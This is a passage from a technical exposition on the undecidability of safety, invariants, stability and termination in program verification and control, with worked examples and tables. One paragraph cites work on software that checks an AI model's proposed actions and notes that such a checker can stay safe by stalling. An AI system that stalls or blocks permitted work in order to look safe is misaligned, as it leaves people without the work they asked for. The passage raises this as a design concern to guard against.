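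Blass and Gurevich, in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, proved that this can happen even in a deterministic program with a single loop. The program has three whole-number variables that start at 0, and it only adds 1, doubles, and halves with rounding down. The deterministic case is harder to prove because a single run has to visit every member of one of the inseparable sets. Blass and Gurevich used the provable and the refutable statements of arithmetic as their two sets, and defined the successor of each statement in stages:

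- When a search finds a new provable statement, they attach it to the end of the run from the start.
- When a search finds a new refutable statement, they link it to a fixed harmful statement.
- If a statement still has no successor when its turn comes, its successor is its own double negation, which is provable or refutable exactly when the original is.

The run from the start then visits all the provable statements and no others, and the statements that lead to harm are exactly the refutable ones. Finally, they translated this system into a Turing machine, then translated the machine into arithmetic, using one variable for the current instruction and two for the halves of the tape.

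An extra variable can make the invariant decidable, but it doesn't make safety any easier to decide. Apt, Bergstra and Meertens (1979), in *Recursive assertions are not enough*, had already found a similar failure for two programs that run one after the other. They also showed that the failure disappears if the programs have an extra variable that grows with every step and doesn't influence anything else. Only finitely many histories can lead to a given value of this variable, so a program can check them all to determine whether a state is reachable. The reachable set is then a decidable invariant, but deciding whether all its members are safe is still the original problem.

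### Invariants of a fixed form

Verification tools restrict their search to sets they can check. Many use convex polyhedra, which are sets described by finitely many linear inequalities, such as x ≥ 0 or 2x − y ≤ 5. A tool usually looks for one polyhedron for each line of the program.

The search is decidable if someone first chooses a template that fixes everything in the invariant except the constants. In the example with (x, y), a template might be "x ≥ a and y ≥ b". The starting state requires a and b to be at most 0. Safety requires b to be at least 0, so b is 0. For each step to preserve the invariant, y + x must be at least 0 whenever x ≥ a and y ≥ 0, so a must also be at least 0. The only solution is a = b = 0, which gives the invariant already found by hand.

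The same method works for any linear program and any template of this kind, because it only requires deciding whether some constants make a statement about linear inequalities true for all states. Algorithms can decide such statements for whole numbers and for fractions. For real-valued variables, Monniaux (2017) observed in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* that the coefficients can be unknown too, as long as the number of inequalities is limited.

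These exact methods are often too slow for large programs, and they can't find an invariant that needs more inequalities than the user allowed. Tools that accept any number of inequalities usually rely on a heuristic called widening. They follow the program for a few steps, drop the bounds that keep changing, and check whether the remaining bounds form an invariant.

Widening can miss a simple invariant. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) describes a loop whose counter rises from 0 to 42 and then returns to 0. A standard tool computes the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, then widens to a range with no upper limit. It therefore fails to prove that the counter stays below 1,000, although the range 0 to 42 would prove it. If the user specifies the starting value less precisely, as anywhere from 0 to 42 instead of exactly 0,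 the proof succeeds.

### Monniaux's theorem

Researchers had used such heuristics without knowing whether an algorithm could replace them. In the 2017 paper, Monniaux hoped to "vindicate forty years of research on heuristics" by proving that no algorithm can tell whether a polyhedral invariant exists. The proof worked only for programs that can test a quadratic equation. Monniaux removed this restriction in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (September 2026). The new theorem holds for deterministic programs with six integer or rational variables and only linear operations.

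The proof translates a machine M with two counters into a program with those two counters and four more variables. The clock t counts M's steps, and the total s is 1 + 2 + ... + t. The variables u and v hold temporary copies of t and s. All variables start at 0, and the program has three kinds of step:

1. Machine step: if u and v are both 0, carry out one instruction of M. Add 1 to t, add the new t to s, and copy t and s into u and v.
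2. Rewinding: if u is at least 1, subtract u from v and then subtract 1 from u.
3. Alarm: if u is 0 and v is −1 or less, go to a harmful line.

After M's fourth instruction, for example, u is 4 and v is 10. Rewinding takes the pair (u, v) through (3, 6), (2, 3) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), after which the next machine step can begin. The alarm never goes off, so the program is safe whether or not M halts, but it has a polyhedral invariant exactly when M halts.

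In the real run, the pairs (u, v) lie on the parabola v = u(u + 1)/2. Rewinding keeps a pair's vertical distance from the parabola constant, so a pair that starts below it stays below it and eventually sets off the alarm. For example, (4, 8) is 2 below the parabola, and rewinding takes it through (3, 4), (2, 1) and (1, −1) to (0, −2). A pair that starts above the parabola ends with u = 0 and v greater than 0, where the program gets stuck without doing harm.

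Suppose first that M never halts. Then some line of the program runs infinitely often, with ever larger values of u. A polyhedron that contains all these states also contains a straight ray along which u grows without limit. The parabola eventually rises above any straight line, including this ray. The polyhedron therefore contains states that lead to the alarm, so it can't be part of an invariant that proves safety.

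Suppose that M halts. The program then has finitely many reachable states, so for each line there is a smallest polyhedron containing the reachable states at that line. This polyhedron also contains mixtures of these states, such as averages. Because the parabola curves upwards, mixing pairs at different points on the parabola gives a pair above it. Two states with u = v = 0 can also have a mixture with u = v = 0, and M may execute one more instruction from there. But the mixture's clock and total are then above their own parabola, so the next rewinding ends with v greater than 0 and the program gets stuck.

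These smallest polyhedra are not yet an invariant. For instance, mixing (0, 0) with (3, 6) can give (1, 2), which rewinds to (0, 1), but every reachable state with u = 0 has v = 0. Monniaux therefore enlarges the polyhedra by loosening the bounds on the other four variables. The bounds stay exact where (u, v) is one of the actual pairs on the parabola and loosen as (u, v) moves further above the curve. If they loosen fast enough, no step leaves the enlarged sets, and the alarm remains unreachable.

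An algorithm that determined whether a polyhedral invariant exists would therefore solve the halting problem for two-counter machines. The question is still semi-decidable, because a program can list all choices of polyhedra and check each one. Each check takes finite time because the three conditions involve only linear arithmetic. The existence of a polyhedral invariant is thus Σ1-complete, while safety is Π1-complete.

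All the programs in the proof are safe, as anyone who understands the rewinding can see. The only difficulty is telling whether a polyhedral invariant can prove it. A tool that searches for such invariants must sometimes fail to give an answer, unless it handles only special programs or a narrower class of polyhedra.

With one variable, polyhedra are intervals, and the problem is decidable. With two to five variables, it remains open. The proof for six variables also needs a program with many lines, but Monniaux notes that with seven variables, one line besides the harmful one is enough.

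### Invariants made of several pieces

A single polyhedron can't describe a set with a gap, such as the numbers below 0 together with those above 10. Many tools therefore allow finite unions of polyhedra, known as semilinear sets. In *On the Monniaux Problem in abstract interpretation*, Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2025) studied programs whose variables change by fixed linear rules. They proved that it is undecidable whether a semilinear invariant separates the start from a given harmful point, even if the program never tests its variables. The problem is decidable for simple loops that apply a single rule repeatedly.

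The 2019 version by Fijalkow and colleagues uses a form of the Post correspondence problem that has nine pairs of words and requires an infinite sequence of pairs. Each pair becomes a linear rule for three variables. One variable records the difference between the two texts built so far, with each text read as a number in which later letters count for less. The other two variables shrink as the texts grow longer. The unsafe point is (0, 0, 0).

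The basic version of the proof considers only closed invariants, which contain every point that their members approach. If the correspondence problem has a solution, the program can get arbitrarily close to the harmful point, so every closed invariant includes that point. If there is no solution, König's lemma gives an N such that every attempt produces a mismatch within the first N letters. The difference then stays at least a fixed distance from 0, and Fijalkow and colleagues use this margin to build a semilinear invariant. They also showed that two rules are enough if the program has 27 variables. A longer argument covers invariants that aren't closed.

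Their algorithm for a single rule must handle cases where no useful semilinear invariant exists. For example, a point may start at (1, 0) and rotate around the origin by an angle that is not a rational fraction of a full turn. It comes arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle, and the only semilinear invariant is the whole plane. The circle is a simple invariant, but describing it requires a quadratic equation.

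Whole-number programs have the same problem. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, gives a program that takes a positive whole number x and calculates x² and then 2x² by repeated addition. The program is safe if the second result is always twice the first. This is obviously true, but no finite combination of linear conditions is an invariant that proves it.

Any such invariant consists of finitely many convex pieces, so one piece contains the states that two different even inputs produce when the program has calculated x² and is about to start on 2x². If the inputs are 2 and 4, the piece also contains the state halfway between them, in which x is 3 and the first result is 10, the average of 4 and 16. The program then adds 3 six times and gets 18 instead of 20, so the invariant contains a state that leads to harm. Shoham then runs this program alongside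 a counter machine that stops everything when it halts. A linear invariant for the combination exists exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether one exists.

| Permitted invariants | Programs | Does a suitable invariant exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear inequalities from a fixed template | Linear | Decidable |
| Polyhedra with a limited number of inequalities | Linear changes to real variables, polynomial tests | Decidable |
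| Polyhedra with any number of inequalities | Linear, six variables | Undecidable |
| Finite unions of polyhedra | A choice between two linear rules, no tests | Undecidable |
| Closed finite unions of polyhedra | One linear rule, no tests | Decidable |
| Combinations of linear conditions on whole numbers | Linear, whole-number variables | Undecidable |

Limiting the system instead of the invariant can also help. In vector addition systems, for example, an unreachable state can always be separated from the start by an invariant that uses only addition and comparison of whole numbers.

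### Choosing actions that stay safe

An agent that can choose its actions needs only a policy that keeps the system safe whatever the environment does, even if other choices could make it unsafe. Suppose the agent sees the current state and always has at least one action available.

In a finite system, an algorithm can find all states from which the agent can stay safe. It starts with the safe set and deletes any state where every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this with the remaining states until nothing changes. Control theorists call the result the viability kernel. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, apply this method to the software that checks an AI model's proposed actions before they take effect. They point out that such software may stay safe by stalling, so they require a separate proof that the agent makes progress.

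In an infinite system the deletions may never end. But if the agent has finitely many actions in each state, every state without a safe policy is deleted after finitely many rounds. If a state survives every round, then for each round at least one of its actions leads only to states that have survived so far. Since there are finitely many actions, one of them does this for infinitely many rounds, and therefore for every round, because the set of surviving states never grows. An agent that always takes such an action stays safe forever.

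If no safe policy exists, a finite tree proves it. At each step, the tree includes every action available to the agent and one reply by the environment to each action, and every branch ends in harm. A program can search for such a tree, so whether a safe policy exists is a Π1 question. The forbidden loading dock shows that the question is Π1-complete, because it is a special case in which the agent has no choices.

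The level of undecidability here depends on the number of actions available to the agent, not on the number of replies available to the environment. If the agent may name any whole number at each step, deciding whether it can build an infinite sequence that never fails a certain check is Σ1-1-complete. When the agent must force a goal instead, unlimited choice for the environment, rather than for the agent, raises the level.

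### A safe policy that no program can follow

Even if a safe policy exists, there may be no program that can carry one out. Imagine an agent that goes through a list of all programs and labels each one 0 or 1. Meanwhile, the system runs each labelled program on that program's own text, a little further at each step. Harm occurs if a program stops and prints its own label.

A safe policy exists, because the agent can give the label 1 to every program that prints 0 and the label 0 to all others. But no program can follow this or any other safe policy. If one could, we could write a program L that reads the text of any program, works through the list until it reaches that program, prints that program's label and stops. When run on its own text, L would print its own label and cause harm, so the policy would not be safe.

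The harmless sequences of labels form an infinite computable tree with no computable infinite branch. Stephen Kleene published the first tree of this kind in 1952. Enayat explains in *Combinatorial objects with no computable instances* that the construction uses recursively inseparable sets. The labelling agent faces the same obstacle, because the programs with label 1 would have to include all of A and nothing from B. König's lemma guarantees that the tree has an infinite branch, but the lemma's proof repeatedly chooses a child with infinitely many descendants, and no program can always identify such a child.

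A program can keep the agent safe for any fixed number of steps by trying every possible list of labels until it finds one that causes no harm in that time. But staying safe for longer may require changing labels near the start of the list, which the agent has already assigned.

An agent with a device that decided the halting problem could follow a safe policy, because the device could determine at each step which actions leave a safe future open. The labelling agent needs less, because every infinite computable tree of this kind has an infinite branch that could not be used to solve the halting problem. This follows from the low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972.

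Having several safe actions can make the problem harder. If exactly one action in each state lets the system stay safe forever, a program can find it by waiting until a finite tree has ruled out each of the others. If several actions are safe, the program can't distinguish them from an unsafe action it hasn't ruled out yet.

With goals, this problem arises only if the environment can choose among infinitely many replies, because otherwise a finite table is enough as a policy. The labelling agent has two actions and its environment has no choices, but its task is harder because a safe policy has to keep working forever, so no finite table can contain it. For a controller that runs on a computer, a proof must therefore show that a safe policy exists and also provide a program that selects a safe action in every state the controller may reach.

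## Long-run behaviour: returning, settling down and converging

A goal concerns one moment of a run and safety concerns every moment, but many tasks never end and require more than avoiding harm. Rintanen gives the example of a robot that repeatedly receives orders to collect a valuable object. If the robot plans for only one order at a time, it will climb into a hole it can't leave if there is an object at the bottom.

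Four properties describe long-run behaviour:

- Recurrence: the run visits a given set of states infinitely often.
- Persistence: from some step on, the run never leaves a given set.
- Convergence: a number computed from each state, such as a temperature, gets as close as one likes to a fixed value and stays that close.
- Stability: every starting state leads towards one state of rest, and runs that start near it stay near it.

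An agent returns to the loading dock infinitely often exactly when it doesn't eventually stay away forever. Recurrence in a set is therefore the negation of persistence in its complement. A run that gets stuck counts here as repeating its last state forever.

Rintanen proved that in finite systems, planning to maintain a property forever, or to revisit a goal forever, is decidable and in the worst case no harder than planning to reach a goal once. This holds even if the agent can't fully observe its state. In one example, an agent keeps returning to the goal by alternating between two actions, although it never finds out when it is there.

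### A single run

In an infinite deterministic system, recurrence has the form "for every time there is a later time at which the agent is at the dock", so it is in Π2. The proof that it is Π2-complete uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program M on input 0. If M halts, the agent walks to the dock and back, then runs M on input 1, and so on. The agent visits the dock infinitely often exactly when M halts on every input. For example, if M halts on inputs 0 to 4 but not on 5, the agent visits five times and never returns. Deciding recurrence would therefore decide whether M halts on every input, a Π2-complete question. Persistence is the negation of recurrence, so it is Σ2-complete.

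No finite record of an agent's visits can show that it violates "infinitely often", because the agent could either keep returning forever or stop after the record ends. The same is true of the responsiveness rule for programs, whereas a finite record is enough to show a violation of safety.

The program can provide evidence beyond a record of visits. If a deterministic system returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever, and one can check whether that loop includes the dock. But an infinite-state system may never repeat a state, so this check isn't always possible.

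Whether a computable sequence of fractions converges to 0 is a harder question still. The definition of convergence, "for every margin there is a time such that at all later times the value is within the margin", has the Π3 pattern. The extra "for every" is needed because fractions can get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. If all values are whole numbers, converging to 0 means being 0 from some time on, which is only a persistence question. If the values are fractions that are never negative and never rise, the question is in Π2, because a value that has come within a margin stays within it.

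The proof that convergence is Π3-complete uses an infinite list of agents, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with its own dock. For every Π3 statement, there is such a list in which every agent eventually stays away from its dock exactly when the statement is true. One program can simulate all the agents by switching among them. After each simulated step, it outputs 1/k if agent k has just arrived at its dock, and 0 otherwise.

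If agent 3, for example, visits infinitely often, the program outputs 1/3 infinitely often, so the sequence doesn't converge to 0. If every agent makes only finitely many visits, then for any k the first k agents eventually stop visiting, and every later output is smaller than 1/k. The sequence therefore converges to 0 exactly when the Π3 statement is true.

### Some runs and all runs

In a branching system, one can ask whether some run has the property or whether every run does. The table gives the level of each question for systems with finitely many successors at each state, and each is complete for its level.

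| Property | Deterministic system | Some run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Π2 | Σ1-1 | Π2 |
| Persistence | Σ2 | Σ2 | Π1-1 |
| Convergence to 0 | Π3 | Σ1-1 | Π1-1 |

The Σ1-1 level for "some run is recurrent" goes back to work by David Harel and colleagues in the 1980s. The proof can reuse the construction for "must reach the goal", in which the agent runs a check after each number of a sequence. A Σ1-1 statement has the form "some infinite sequence never passes the check". Here the system picks each number by raising a counter one step at a time and choosing when to stop. The agent visits the dock each time the sequence fails the check, and stays away forever once it passes.

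A run with infinitely many dock visits exists exactly when the statement is true. A run that raises one counter forever visits the dock only finitely often, so the recurrence condition excludes it. The system can therefore choose from infinitely many numbers even though each state has at most two successors. Fairness assumptions had the same effect on "must reach the goal".

Refuting "every run is recurrent" is easier than establishing "some run is recurrent". A counterexample is a finite run to some state followed by an infinite run that avoids the dock. By König's lemma, the infinite part exists exactly when there are dock-avoiding runs of every finite length from that state. The existence of a counterexample is therefore a Σ2 condition, because it says that there is a finite run such that, for every length, some dock-avoiding run of that length continues it. If the environment can pick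 any number in a single step, the lemma no longer applies, and every entry for a branching system becomes Σ1-1 or Π1-1.

### Every starting number

Stability concerns all starting states at once. The best-known question of this type in arithmetic is the Collatz problem of whether every positive whole number leads to 1. *Loop Termination and Generalized Collatz Sequences* (Carelli, 2026) described the problem as open in May 2026.

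*Iteration of functions and contractibility of acyclic 2-complexes* (2019) defines the general version as a function on the positive whole numbers with a fixed modulus m. The function sends a number x that leaves remainder i on division by m to a_i · x + b_i, where a_i and b_i are fractions that depend only on i. The original rule has m = 2, a_0 = 1/2, b_0 = 0, a_1 = 3 and b_1 = 1.

Conway proved in 1972 that such functions can carry out any computation. As in Minsky's coding, the exponents of different primes can serve as counters. For example, the rule "multiply even numbers by 3/2 and leave odd numbers alone" takes 12 = 2² · 3 to 18 and then to 27 = 3³, which moves two items from the first counter to the second. The remainder on division by m again serves as the test for zero.

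Conway's theorem concerns individual starting numbers. Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon later proved that the question of whether every starting number reaches 1 is Π2-complete, as *Non-Definability of Reachability in Büchi Arithmetic for a Family of Generalized Collatz* (2026) reports.

The same level appears in two-dimensional systems with simple rules. Ben-Amram (2013), in *Mortality of Iterated Piecewise Affine Functions over the Integers*, studied functions that divide the space into finitely many regions and apply a linear formula plus a constant in each. For integer points in two dimensions, it is Π2-complete to decide whether every starting point eventually reaches 0. If a single formula applies to the whole space, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time.

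Carelli found Collatz-like behaviour in even simpler programs. Each is a loop with one whole-number variable x, whose next value x' can be any whole number that satisfies given linear inequalities. For example, suppose x is at least 1 and 3x' must be at least 4x and at most 4x + 1. Starting from 6, the only possible run is 6, 8, 11, 15, 20, 27, 36, 48, 64. It ends there because neither 256 nor 257 is a multiple of 3. In general, the loop stops exactly when x leaves remainder 1 on division by 3.

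No one knows whether an algorithm can decide if such a loop has an infinite run. Carelli proved that if some run repeats a value, there is also a run that cycles through at most two values, which a program can check for. For runs that never repeat a value, the answer depends on a conjecture that sequences of a certain Collatz type always reach a particular remainder. If the conjecture is true, termination of one-variable loops is decidable in polynomial time. Any algorithm that decides termination for these loops would also settle instances of the conjecture that are still open.

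### Stability in a bounded space

Questions about every starting point are easier for some systems with real-valued states than for systems with whole-number states. A saturated linear system has a state of n real numbers. At each step it multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A and then clips every coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. In one dimension with A = 2, a start at 0.1 leads to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, where the system stays. With A = 1/2, every start converges to 0.

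Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, considered matrices with rational entries and proved that each of these questions is undecidable:

- Does every starting point converge to 0?
- Is the system globally asymptotically stable, meaning that every start converges to 0 and starts near 0 stay near it?
- Does every start reach 0 exactly after finitely many steps?
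- Is there one number of steps after which every start has reached 0?

Researchers had long known that such systems can simulate a Turing machine, which makes questions about a single starting point undecidable. Questions about all starting points need a stronger proof, because most points don't represent any stage of a normal computation. Blondel and colleagues used Philip Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every configuration, including those with arbitrary symbols on the whole infinite tape.

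If a Turing machine halts from every such configuration, it does so within some fixed number of steps that doesn't depend on the configuration. This makes the property semi-decidable, unlike halting on every finite input, which may have no such bound. The bound exists because the set of infinite tapes is compact, as are closed and bounded regions of space. Compactness plays the same role here as König's lemma does for runs.

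Compactness also makes global asymptotic stability of saturated linear systems semi-decidable. A program first checks that all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value, which guarantees that runs without clipping converge to 0. It then calculates the set of states reachable from the whole box after 1, 2, 3 and more steps, and answers "yes" once this set lies strictly inside the box. No clipping occurs from then on, so every run converges to 0. If the system is stable, the set must get strictly inside the box after finitely many steps.

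Among systems that eventually bring every starting state to exactly 0, no computable function of the dimension n bounds how many steps this can take. For example, Blondel and colleagues showed that for infinitely many n, some such system takes more than 2^n steps.

They also found that some unstable systems have no repeating run apart from staying at 0. A program can search for such runs of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, so if every unstable system had such a run, instability would be semi-decidable. Stability is already semi-decidable, so it would then be decidable.

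Stability is decidable for some special matrices A, such as symmetric ones, but it remains undecidable if some power of A is zero. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000) considered a wider class of functions, which use a different linear formula plus a constant in each region. They proved that stability is undecidable in two dimensions if the function may jump at the borders between regions. If the function must be continuous, stability is decidable in one dimension and undecidable in three.

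These theorems also apply to model predictive control, a standard method in industry in which a controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to choose its next action. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, considered a machine whose next state is z = 2Ax + u, where x is the current state and u is the action. The controller minimises |u|² + |z|² and must keep z in the box. Since u = z − 2Ax, this sum equals 2|z − Ax|² plus a term that doesn't depend on z, so the controller chooses the point in the box nearest to Ax, which is Ax with its coordinates clipped. Every saturated linear system can arise this way, so no algorithm can decide stability for all such controllers, even though they optimise over only one step.

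### Cellular automata and limit sets

A cellular automaton is an infinite row of cells, each in one of finitely many states. At each step, one rule updates all the cells simultaneously, based on the states of each cell and its neighbours. The automaton's limit set contains the arrangements that can still occur no matter how many steps have passed.

In 1992 Jarkko Kari proved that no algorithm can decide whether the limit set contains only one arrangement, meaning that every starting arrangement ends in the same uniform state. When it does, compactness again gives one number of steps that is enough for all starting arrangements, so the question is semi-decidable.

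Kari proved in 1994 that, if the number of cell states is unrestricted, any property that depends only on an automaton's limit set is undecidable unless all automata have it or none do. For one-dimensional automata, however, it is decidable whether every arrangement has a predecessor. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the answer depends on which cell states the automaton has as well as on its limit set.

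### Growth under changing matrices

Sometimes an engineer needs to know only that a system never grows without limit. Suppose that at each step the environment applies one of two matrices to the state. The state can grow without limit even if applying either matrix repeatedly would keep it bounded. For example, the matrices A = (0 2; 0 0) and B = (0 0; 2 0), written row by row, each turn any state into 0 when applied twice in a row, but alternating them multiplies some states by 4 every two steps.

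Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether all products of two given rational matrices stay below some bound. They started from an undecidable problem about machines that move randomly between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the input letter. The problem is to decide whether some input word makes the probability of success greater than a given threshold λ.

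The reduction represents each letter by a matrix and adds a restart matrix. The restart keeps only the successful fraction of the total weight and multiplies it by 1/λ. If a word succeeds with probability above λ, each repetition of the word followed by the restart multiplies the weight by more than 1, so the products grow without limit. If there is no such word, all products stay bounded. A standard construction then combines all these matrices into two larger ones.

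Boundedness isn't even semi-decidable. A program can confirm that a word above the threshold exists by trying all words, so if another program could confirm every bounded case, the two together would decide whether such a word exists, which is undecidable. With whole-number matrices, boundedness is decidable, because the products are bounded exactly when there are only finitely many distinct products.

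Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether an algorithm can decide if all long products shrink to 0 exponentially. This property is semi-decidable because, when it holds, all products of some fixed length have size below 1.

### Moving particles and Arnold's question

In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that one particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional force field can simulate a Turing machine. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, point out that this makes practically any question about the long-run behaviour of a single path undecidable. Moore's result applies even if the particle's starting point is known exactly, so the difficulty differs from that of chaos, where small errors in measuring the starting point grow quickly.

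In 1976 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold considered systems in which polynomials with rational coefficients determine how fast each coordinate changes. He asked whether an algorithm can decide if a point of rest is stable, a property that depends on all paths near the point. He later conjectured that no such algorithm exists for sufficiently high degree and dimension.

*Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves the conjecture for Lyapunov stability, which requires only that paths starting close enough to the rest point stay close to it. The smallest dimension for which the paper proves undecidability is five.

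The proof has to work for every starting state, including those that don't represent a valid configuration of the machine. Korda therefore used a machine that runs a program for a limited number of steps. If the program reaches the limit without halting, the machine erases everything except the limit, raises it by one, loads the correct input and starts again. From any whole-number state, the machine restarts at most T times if the program halts after T steps, and infinitely often if it never halts. Korda's differential equation simulates this machine and moves the state outwards at each restart, so the rest point is stable exactly when the program halts.

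Counting ordinary steps would not have worked. A nonsense starting state may contain an arbitrarily large step limit, so even when the program halts, no single bound would cover all starting states.

In a homogeneous system of degree d, multiplying the state by a positive number c multiplies all the speeds by c^d. Shevchenko and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a system is globally asymptotically stable is Σ1-complete for every odd d from 3 upwards, if the dimension is high enough. The problem is decidable for d = 1 and for even d.

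The question is semi-decidable because every stable system of this type has a certificate called a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the system comes to rest. Amir Ali Ahmadi and Bachir El Khadir proved that such a system always has a Lyapunov function with a particular algebraic form. A program can search for one by trying this form at increasing degrees and checking each degree with Alfred Tarski's algorithm for statements about real numbers. For Lyapunov stability, Korda's reduction maps programs that halt to stable systems and programs that don't halt to unstable ones, so no program can confirm every unstable case.

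Allowing for small numerical errors doesn't make stability decidable in general. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) relaxes the definitions of stability by a tolerance δ. Without bounds on time and space, relaxed Lyapunov stability is still undecidable, at level Π1, and relaxed asymptotic stability is undecidable and in Σ2.

### Ranking functions

The corresponding certificate for programs is a ranking function, a value that can't fall forever. We used one earlier to prove that the warehouse agent always finishes unloading a delivery, but ranking functions can also prove long-run properties. If the value never rises, and it falls every time the agent visits the dock, then the agent visits the dock only finitely often. A proof of recurrence needs a value that falls at every step the agent takes while away from the dock, though it may jump to any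 new value after a visit. For an agent that unloads one delivery after another, the number of items left in the current delivery is such a value.

*Termination analysis with interpolation-based transition invariant generation* (Britikov, Blicha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the obvious choice fails. The variable x is positive and u is at most 10. Each step either lowers x by 1 or, if u is below 10, raises both x and u by 1. The loop stops when x reaches 0. Although x can rise, x + 2(10 − u) falls by 1 at every step, so the loop always ends.

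Their method can also prove termination with several simpler arguments. In this example, any stretch of a run either raises u or lowers x, but u can't keep rising above 10 and x can't keep falling below 0. By a general theorem, every run ends if finitely many arguments of this kind cover all stretches, not just single steps.

A recurrent set certifies the opposite, that some run never ends. It contains a starting state and at least one successor of each of its members. For example, suppose a loop lowers an integer x by 1 or 2 at each step and stops only at 0. The nonzero integers form a recurrent set, because a run can jump from 1 to −1 and continue downwards forever. If the loop instead stops as soon as x is 0 or less, every run ends, with x as the ranking function.

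Britikov and colleagues search for both certificates at once and use partial results from one search to guide the other. Their method solved 761 cases from the Termination Competition, an annual contest for such tools, while the established tool T2 solved 1,002. It solved eight that none of the three competing tools solved, including two that no tool had ever solved in the competition.

No system of finite certificates can prove every true case of recurrence, because recurrence would then be semi-decidable, which it is not. A deterministic system that keeps returning to the dock always has a ranking function, namely the number of steps until the next visit. A program can compute this number by running the system until it reaches the dock, but proving that the program always finishes requires proving that the system keeps returning, which is the original problem.

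### Checking temporal properties through termination

Engineers often write long-run requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (Rosarius, 2026) describes MoAT, a tool that uses termination provers to check such requirements for programs with unbounded whole-number variables.

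One example is a program that counts x down to 0, restores its original value and starts again. The program never stops, but it should satisfy the requirement "whenever the countdown location is reached, x is eventually at most 0". MoAT checks this as follows:

1. It builds a finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement. The automaton guesses a moment in the countdown after which x stays positive forever.
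2. It combines the automaton with the program. A run of the combination represents a violation exactly when it visits certain marked locations infinitely often.
3. It looks for a ranking argument that rules out such runs, and for a reachable loop that would produce one.

In the combined program, the only loop through a marked location lowers x and runs only while x is positive. This loop can't continue forever, so the requirement holds. A program can therefore run forever and still satisfy a long-run property because one part of it always terminates.

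Rosarius tested MoAT and four other tools on 318 C programs with four requirements each, for a total of 1,272 tasks. The requirements all involve x, the program variable whose name comes first alphabetically. They were that the program ends without x ever being negative, that x eventually leaves the range from −64 to 63, that x is non-negative infinitely often, and that whenever x is below −5, it eventually becomes positive. Each tool had one minute per task.

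| Tool | Ends, x never negative | Leaves the range | Infinitely often | Becomes positive | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoAT | 304 | 311 | 305 | 302 | 1,222 |
| MuVal | 285 | 313 | 307 | 307 | 1,212 |
| nuXmv | 226 | 304 | 294 | 297 | 1,121 |
| Ultimate | 218 | 286 | 251 | 252 | 1,007 |
| LTL-VerP | 200 | 46 | 130 | 136 | 512 |

MoAT solved 96 per cent of the tasks and took 1.11 seconds on average, compared with 5.02 seconds for MuVal. Rosarius used one recommended setting for LTL-VerP throughout, whereas the tool's earlier published score used the best of many settings for each program, so the two results aren't comparable.

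MoAT proved that 107 programs meet the "infinitely often" requirement, found violations in 198 and gave no answer for 13. It refutes a requirement by finding a loop that can run forever, so it needs only a finite argument about the program's text and doesn't have to observe an infinite run. Some violating runs contain no loop that the tool can recognise.

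## Chance and hidden information

So far, a single run that misses the goal has counted as a failure, however unlikely that run is. The robot at the sticking door fails the "must" test because of one run in which the door never opens. If each push instead opens the door with probability 1/10, independently of earlier pushes, the chance that the door is still shut after n pushes is 0.9^n, which tends to 0. The robot then reaches the office with probability 1, even though the run in which the door never opens still exists.

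A Markov chain is a transition system in which each step has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. A finite Markov chain reaches a goal with probability 1 exactly when the goal is reachable from every state the chain can enter before reaching it. The graph of possible steps is therefore enough to decide the question. When this condition holds, there are a number N and a probability α > 0 such that, from every such state, the chain reaches the goal within N steps with probability at least α. The chance of missing the goal for k successive blocks of N steps is at most (1 − α)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows. An infinite chain may have no such N and α.

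### The random walk

Suppose bin A holds one item. Each step adds an item with probability p or removes one with probability 1 − p, until the bin is empty. Let r be the probability that the bin ever empties. The first step either empties it or leaves two items. To empty from there, the count must drop to one and then to zero, and each drop has probability r. Therefore r = (1 − p) + p · r².

This equation has the solutions 1 and (1 − p)/p. The chance of emptying the bin within n steps starts at 0 and grows with n, but it can't exceed either solution, so r is the smaller of the two. If p is at most 1/2, the bin therefore empties with probability 1. If p is 0.6, it empties with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

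The states and possible steps are the same at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. In both cases, some run never empties the bin, but the bin can still become empty from every state. So a method that uses only the graph cannot distinguish the two cases.

The probabilities may also depend on the number of items in the bin, as in a network where congestion makes new messages more likely. *About Decisiveness of Dynamic Probabilistic Models* (Finkel, Haddad and Ye, 2023) gives the general test. Let ρ_n be the probability of removing an item divided by the probability of adding one when the bin holds n items, and let S = 1 + ρ_1 + ρ_1ρ_2 + ρ_1ρ_2ρ_3 + .... If S is infinite, the bin empties with probability 1. Otherwise, a bin that starts with one item empties with probability (S − 1)/S. At p = 0.6 every ratio is 2/3, so S is 3 and the probability is again 2/3. If the chance of adding an item is (n + 1)/(2n +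 1), adding is always more likely than removing, but S is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite, so the bin still empties with probability 1.

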